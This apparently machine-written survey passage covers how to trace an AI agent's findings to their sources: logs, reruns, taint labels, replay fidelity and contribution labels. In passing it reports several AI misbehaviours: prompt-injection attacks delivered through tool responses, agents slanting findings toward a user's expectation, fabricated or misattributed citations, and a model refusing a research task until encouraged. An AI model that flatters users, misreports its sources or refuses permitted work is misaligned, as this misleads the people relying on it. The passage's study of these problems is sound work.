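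*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, applies the same distinction to AI agents. *Use* means that the software supplied an item to a step. *Depend-on* means that the step would have gone differently without the item. A step may use ten documents and depend on only one. The software can log each use as it happens, but dependence has to be inferred, for example by removing the item and running the step again. *Support* is a separate relation, similar to corroborative attribution.

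Suppose the survey agent reads an instruction saying that the user expects a negative effect, reads a regression table with a negative estimate, and reports a negative effect. The log links the report to both the instruction and the table. Now suppose two agents have identical logs, and someone reruns each agent many times with part of the context missing. The figures are invented.

| What the agent reads | Agent A reports a negative effect | Agent B reports a negative effect |
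|---|---|---|
| Instruction and table | 90% | 90% |
| Table only | 88% | 35% |
| Instruction only | 10% | 85% |

Agent A's conclusion depends on the table and agent B's mostly on the instruction. A more detailed log would not reveal this difference, because it would only break the same events into smaller parts. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers who want auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of their budget on the ability to replay runs and on careful human judgement of what supports what.

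Without a rerun, a log can prove that the agent ran the code behind a number, or that it tried forty specifications before reporting one. It can also rule out influence, because a step can't be affected by something the agent used only later. If the agent opened a published article only after writing its conclusion, opening the article did not cause the conclusion. This argument needs a complete log, since the agent might have seen the same text earlier in a search result or an old note. Even a complete log can't rule out the influence of what the model learned about the article in training.

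People and models still try to read causes directly from logs, with poor results. Shah reports that on Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, the best method identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

Patterns across many logs can mislead too. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined 9,199 runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded. In 84.9% of them, the attack had arrived in a response from an online service. This doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between service responses and local sources such as files.

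*Agent libOS*, a system for running agents, labels some links in its logs "causal". According to its 2026 description, these links record structural relations between log entries and are not meant to explain why the model acted.

### Following values and trust labels

Tracing individual pieces of data can reveal more about a single run than an ordinary log does. Suppose an agent reads a web page and then sends an email. An ordinary log lists both events, but it may not show whether the recipient's address came from the user or from the page. Wang and colleagues describe Agent-Sentry, which traces the source of each *argument* (a value the agent passes to a tool, such as an email's recipient) and uses that information to decide whether to allow the call.

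Other systems attach labels that travel with the data. Fides labels each piece of data with how confidential it is and how far to trust it, then uses those labels to enforce rules about where the data may go. NeuroTaint looks for influence that survives paraphrasing or storage in memory. CaMeL keeps the agent's sequence of actions separate from outside data, which limits how much a web page can affect what the agent does.

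In the standard approach to labelling, a result takes the lowest level of trust found among its inputs. This suits security, where blocking a harmless email usually does less harm than leaking private data. When used for attribution, it can overstate an input's influence. Once the survey agent had read the leading instruction, everything it wrote afterwards would carry that instruction's label, whether it behaved like agent A or agent B. The label shows only that the instruction could have influenced the output, though its absence is good evidence of no influence if the system tracks every path.

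Tracing works best when an agent copies something distinctive. If it outputs an email address that appears on one web page and nowhere else in its context, the address almost certainly came from that page. A conclusion that immigration lowers support for welfare is harder to trace because it contains no such distinctive detail.

### Execution lineage

An ordinary agent keeps its earlier messages in one growing conversation, and any step may use any of them. In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) propose dividing the work into steps that declare their inputs in advance and receive nothing else from the workflow. Each step publishes one result for later steps to use. They call this *execution lineage*, in contrast to *prompt lineage*, a history of prompts and messages.

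The system gives every step $v$ an identity,

$$k_v = h\bigl(\sigma_v,\ x_v,\ \{k_u : u \in \text{pred}(v)\}\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the step's specification, $x_v$ is a fingerprint of its inputs, and the $k_u$ are the identities of the steps directly before it. The function $h$ turns all of this into one short code. If someone edits an early step, its code changes, and so do the codes of all the steps that depend on it. The system reruns those steps and restores the saved results of the others. "Replay" here means restoring a saved result, with no new call to the model.

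Rosen and Rosen tested this with GPT-5.2 on a policy memo about expanding remote medical care, using three runs per condition. In one task, new information arrived about staff recruitment, which the memo did not depend on. Execution lineage left the memo unchanged in every run. An ordinary agent rewrote it every time and added recruitment material in two of the three runs. Telling the agent which source had changed did not help; it added the material in all three runs.

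In another task, they added a budget limit to an intermediate document. Every system included the limit in the final memo, but only execution lineage kept all the other documents consistent with it. The design nearly guarantees these results, because the system already had a record of which documents depended on which. The results show that the mechanism works if someone has specified the dependencies correctly.

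For attribution, the main benefit is that the declared inputs limit what could have influenced each step. If the step that chooses control variables never receives the user's expectation, directly or through an earlier result, then the expectation did not influence that choice. An experimenter can also give the leading instruction only to the step that writes the report, rerun that step, and compare the result with that of a run in which the analysis steps also received the instruction. This would show whether the instruction mainly affects the analysis or the way the agent describes it. A declared input was available to the step but may not have affected it, so finding its effect takes an experiment like those in the section on editing prompts.

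### When a replay doesn't match the original

To restart an agent partway through a run, an experimenter has to restore everything it was working from. According to Shah, a model decides from the system prompt, its tool descriptions and the full message history. With all of these restored, a model on a provider's servers may still respond differently at temperature zero, partly because its arithmetic varies with how many requests the server handles together. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed repeated its responses exactly.

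Providers also change their models, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. The recorder can also rerun the agent's code using the model's saved responses. This helps find faults in the code, but a saved response can't show how the model would have answered a different prompt.

Live services cause a similar problem. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that rerunning an agent on a tool whose data have changed tests something different from rerunning it on a saved response. But if an edited prompt leads the agent to make a new request, there is no saved response to return. Rerunning an agent with live tools can also repeat real actions, such as issuing a refund, so Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools.

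A replay can also differ from the original run because of details that nobody saved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The snapshots matched the original in every recorded detail and used the same random seed, but their continuations differed from it in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

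Five copies of each snapshot always agreed, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and saving it made all 24 cases match. The experiment used no language model and the final scores never changed, so it doesn't show how often such gaps would mislead someone investigating a real agent.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found related problems in 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When they reran the recorded code with the declared settings, 42 runs matched the original. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Much of this difference was harmless. Ignoring printed text and comparing only the databases and test results shrinks the gap from 26 runs to four.

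But a match can also mislead. In one case, both reconstructions of the run produced the same printed text and database contents. Liu and Lu then logged out and tried an earlier login token, which one reconstruction accepted and the other rejected. The reconstructions had created different tokens, and the log showed only the first.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that anyone who attributes a failure to an agent's history also replay the unedited run and report how closely it matches the original. Without that check, a difference that seems to come from an edited instruction could come from the replay itself.

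### What the log leaves out

Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a customer's log lacks the original text, and an experimenter can't restart the model from the middle of its reasoning. Even the full text is only the agent's own account. Wang and colleagues call a link based on such an account *declared* and consider it weaker than a link that the software logged or that someone inferred afterwards.

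Memories that the agent wrote itself create another gap. A saved note such as "this user prefers positive findings" might repeat something the user said, summarise a web page or be the agent's own guess. If the system stores only the note, an investigator can trace a conclusion back to the note but not to the note's source. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each memory with its source, the time, what the agent did to the original information, and any later changes. None of the memory systems they reviewed fully handled conflicts between memories or checked memories against evidence.

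A user's log also lacks any system prompt that the developer keeps private. The user can still compare two versions of a question, as long as the system prompt stays the same. But only someone with access to the system prompt can remove a sentence from it and measure the effect.

Even a developer may have good reason not to log everything, since prompts and tool arguments can contain passwords or personal data. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that tests agents with recorded runs and removes sensitive values before saving anything. This protects people, but an investigator can't later test the influence of the removed text.

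Finally, whoever keeps a log may be able to change it. PROV lets people record who made a provenance record and when, but an operator could falsify that too. Wang and colleagues found no reported protection against later edits in any of the observability and provenance systems they compared. This matters in disputes like the one over the matplotlib agent, whose anonymous operator supplied the only public copy of its instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a system could commit to the entries and their order so that later deletions would be detectable without revealing private content. This would protect the log once the commitment was made, but it could not correct an entry that was wrong when it was recorded.

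## How should the origin of a finding be labelled?

The log of an agent's run can be thousands of lines long, but readers of the agent's report usually see only a sentence and perhaps a citation for each finding. A label on that sentence could give them some of the information in the log. But it could also go beyond what anyone has tested, for example by naming a source as the origin of a finding when the source is only known to agree with it.

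### A source for every statement

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, cites a source for every statement in its final reports, either a notebook containing its code or a publication. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten data analyses and literature searches, then uses summaries of the results to choose the next ones. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

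To measure accuracy, the researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to reproduce each one or find support for it in the literature. Overall, the scientists reproduced or found support for 79.4% of the statements. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Tested | Held up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
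| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

Synthesis statements were the least accurate, although with only 19 of them the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Labelling these statements as interpretation would usefully warn readers. But the test measured only accuracy. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so a correct statement could pass even if it cited the wrong notebook.

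In one of the reports, the synthesis went beyond its sources. Kosmos analysed the chemistry of cooled mouse brains and found that some building blocks of DNA and RNA had increased while their precursors had decreased. It concluded that the cells were recycling old material rather than making more from scratch. Its measurements closely matched those of the original study, but the dataset recorded only the amounts present at one time, not how fast the cells were making anything, so it could not rule out new production.

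Mitchener and colleagues also report three runs in which Kosmos reproduced existing findings without opening the manuscripts that contained them. Two of the findings were unpublished or had appeared after the models' training ended. They describe the third only as published and not accessed by Kosmos during the run, so a model could have learned it in training.

### Citations added after the fact

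Suppose the survey agent writes from memory that immigration lowers support for welfare, then searches for a paper that agrees and cites it. The citation may be a good one, because a reader can check the claim against the paper. But it is corroborative rather than contributive, because the agent would have written the same sentence if the paper did not exist.

Wang and colleagues note that different runs can produce the same set of links between claims and evidence, so nobody can reconstruct a run from those links alone. An agent that read a paper before making a claim could publish the same report, including references, as an agent that found the paper afterwards.

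A faulty citation sometimes shows that a claim did not come from the cited source. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that was working on a problem about knots without internet access. The model justified a step by citing Theorem 3.1 of a paper that does not exist, so it can't have learned the step from that paper.

Training the model to use search tools made invented papers much rarer, but the model still cited real papers for results they didn't contain. In one answer, it attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it. The model may have remembered a false claim and attached a plausible reference, or it may have misread a source. If, according to the log, the model never opened the paper during the run, a misreading is much less likely.

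A system can avoid overclaiming by choosing its labels carefully. "Supported by" is accurate whenever the source backs the statement, and "checked against" suits a source that the agent found after reaching the finding. "Derived from" is a causal claim, so it needs evidence that the agent would have written something different without the source.

### Labels for human and AI contributions

Mathematicians face a similar problem when they describe how much of a proof came from an AI system. Feng and colleagues built Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. They worry that exaggerated reports of AI mathematics spread easily because only a few experts can judge most results, so they propose a grid inspired by the levels of automation used for cars. One axis rates a result's significance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). The other classifies the work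 as primarily human, human–AI collaboration, or essentially autonomous. They also propose "human-AI interaction cards" to document how people and an AI system worked together.

Labelling autonomy and novelty separately prevents some misleading headlines. Aletheia autonomously solved all or part of four of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Feng and colleagues rated the novelty of three of these results as negligible and the fourth as minor. They concluded that many such problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

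The label "essentially autonomous" describes how a proof was found, and it can leave out a lot of human work. Aletheia produced all the mathematics in a paper about quantities called eigenweights without human intervention. But people chose the question, which came from earlier work by human mathematicians, and a person wrote the final paper because the researchers believe that only people can take responsibility for its contents. People also picked this success from a wider test in which the AI made no autonomous progress on most problems.

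The Erdős project shows how large that selection can be. Aletheia attempted 700 problems and returned 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that experts could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were valid only for a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, and 13 were correct answers to the intended question. Feng and colleagues then sorted the 13 by origin:

- Two were complete new solutions.
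- Two were new solutions to part of a problem.
- Four were "independent rediscoveries" of solutions that people later found in the literature.
- Five were solutions that Aletheia itself had located in the literature.

To support the label "independent rediscovery", the researchers searched the agent's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied the published solution directly. This check can't rule out that the solution came from the model's training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a model may reproduce something it absorbed in training without crediting it, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". "No copying found in the log" would be a more accurate label.

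Other researchers have proposed different scales. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) covers research in mathematics and machine learning, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) covers science in general, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) covers the development of AI systems. All three scales and the grid for mathematics include a Level 4, but it means something different in each.

| Scale | Meaning of Level 4 |
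|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A landmark breakthrough, whoever made it |
| *The Agentic Researcher* | The AI works for hours or days on a researcher's plan, with occasional human review |
| *ZGCM-1* | The AI plans and carries out work independently towards goals that people set |
| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | The AI runs a research programme, including its smaller questions, within a broad field that people choose |

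A "Level 4" label means almost nothing without the name of its scale. Even on one scale, a single level may not fit a whole project. *ZGCM-1* rates AI at Level 4 for running experiments but at Level 2 for designing model architectures and learning algorithms, and recommends rating each task separately.

### Applying the labels to recent results

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had been combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the full problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude proposed the length of a chain of transformations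 central to the argument.

On Feng and colleagues' grid, this would be a landmark breakthrough by human–AI collaboration. But the same category includes one of their own papers in which the roles were nearly reversed. Aletheia suggested the overall strategy, and the human authors turned it into a rigorous proof. Readers therefore can't tell from the category who had the main idea.

A more detailed label would depend heavily on Alpöge's account. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his description of them drew on a machine-written summary. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) adds that Claude compiled his timeline of the work. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a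 computer checks every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs, but those checks don't show who thought of each step.

Another example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate refutations in October 2026. Anthropic said that an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm with no human input. That may be true of the discovery itself, but not of the whole project, since people built the model and decided to publish the result. To assess even the narrower claim, an outsider would need the prompt, the full transcript and the number of other attempts.

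Author names are no more informative about where a finding came from. The reference list of *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) names "Claude (Anthropic)" as the author of one refutation and "OpenAI" as that of the other. This difference may only reflect how the companies sign their work. The paper's own note on AI assistance does not identify which "parts of the mathematical arguments" OpenAI Codex helped develop.

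Significance can be just as hard to reduce to one number. The refutations overturned a central assumption of computer science, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type offer no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables, far more than any real problem could have.

A small amount of human input may also have a large effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes an attack on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES. Anthropic credited the attack almost entirely to Claude Mythos Preview. The model at first refused the task because it considered further progress impossible. It explored more creative approaches only after a researcher encouraged it to look for "genuinely novel ideas". It then worked for three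 days with three more substantive prompts. Humans wrote a negligible amount of the text, but the result might not exist without that one message. Restarting the model from its refusal many times, with and without the message, would show how much the message mattered.

A proof by OpenAI showed that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the theory behind the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the proof in their review, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on. An autonomy label would not show this missing credit, because it divides the work between a model and the people using it and leaves out anyone whose ideas the model had read or learned.

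Computer checking doesn't solve this problem, since a proof can be correct without crediting its sources. Alessandro Masullo, who was developing a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis, avoided AI partly because he feared losing credit, according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

Labels should also state the origin of a result separately from how it was checked, because readers need both facts and can't infer one from the other. When Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, another problem in computer science, it named an internal Claude model as the author. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the proof's documentation also stated that no human mathematician had checked it, although Lean had.

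### Publishing the prompts

For data analysis, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* recommends publishing the exact prompts "on par with code and data", together with the range of results from other reasonable analyses. It recommends this because users may influence an AI assistant much as the experiment's persona prompts did, especially by repeatedly asking for supporting evidence. The record should therefore include every message the user sent during the analysis, not just the opening prompt.

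Published prompts let other people rerun the analysis, but they don't reveal how many times the original user ran it. Suppose a neutral prompt gives the result a user wants in 10% of runs. The chance of getting it at least once in 20 runs is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

This would cost about $34 at Miao and colleagues' price per run. The user could then publish the genuine prompt, code and data from the successful run and leave out the other runs.

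Feng and colleagues' test of Aletheia on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, is a good model of disclosure. They pasted in the problems unchanged, filtered the answers with a prompt fixed in advance, and reported both of their runs. By majority expert opinion, one run solved four problems and the other five, and six problems had a correct solution from at least one run. Publishing only the best answers would therefore have made a single run look more reliable than it was. By contrast, they note that OpenAI acknowledged giving its own system human guidance on these problems but did not disclose what it was.

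An archive of prompts and outputs also needs clear labels. Google DeepMind published such an archive for Aletheia, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the archive's documentation identifies two outputs that Aletheia did not produce.

### A report with five labelled claims

Labels can also apply to individual claims in a data report. The following scheme is illustrative, not an existing standard, and all the figures are invented. The survey agent's prompt contains a request for a message to policymakers and a statement that the user expects a negative effect. An investigator runs the agent 20 times under the original conditions and 20 times under each of five altered ones, then counts how often each claim appears.

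| Claim in the report | Label | Test behind the label |
|---|---|---|
| "Governments should take this relationship into account." | Instructed | Appears in 19 of 20 runs, but in 1 of 20 without the request for a policy message |
| "Support for public housing is lower where more residents were born abroad." | Found in data | Appears in 18 of 20 runs, in 17 of 20 when the user expects the opposite, and in 1 of 20 with shuffled data |
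| "Earlier studies of this question disagree." | Recalled | Appears in 20 of 20 runs and in 19 of 20 with an empty folder; the agent opened no studies |
| "Respondents in one country probably misread a question." | Inferred | Appears in 14 of 20 runs, but in none after the investigator replaces that country's unusual answers; no document or calculation states it |
| "The relationship is weaker in richer countries." | Unresolved | Appears in 12 of 20 runs, in 7 of 20 when the user expects the opposite, and in 8 of 20 with shuffled data |

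The claim about public housing and the claim about the misread question both depend on the data, but they have different labels because the first is the direct result of a calculation and the second is the agent's explanation of a pattern. The last claim might come from the user's expectation, the data, both or neither, since chance could explain either of the differences.

The six sets of runs would cost about $200 at the same price and take about 30 hours if done one after another. A person or another model would also have to judge 600 times whether a claim appears in a report. An investigator could save some of this effort by labelling only the claims that affect a decision. A new model or a substantially different prompt would require new tests.

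Readers could easily mistake such labels for ratings of reliability. A finding labelled "found in data" could still be wrong, because the survey could have a biased sample or the analysis could contain an error. A well-known fact from the model's training may be the most reliable statement in a report, even though it would be labelled "recalled".

A single label also leaves out joint causes, such as a user's expectation that made the agent look harder for a misread question. The tests don't rule out the prompt's influence on the claim about public housing. Reversing the user's expectation reduced the number of runs containing the claim only from 18 to 17, but with so few runs, the true drop in frequency could be as large as 25 percentage points.

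An agent that labels its own claim "found in data" is only adding another self-report, so readers should be able to see what test supports the label and who ran it.

Finally, labels cover only the claims in the report. If the user's expectation led the agent to leave out a positive estimate for unemployment benefits, the report would be slanted even if every remaining claim had an accurate label. The investigator could detect the omission in the same 120 runs by also looking for findings that appear often when the user expects the opposite but are missing from the original report.
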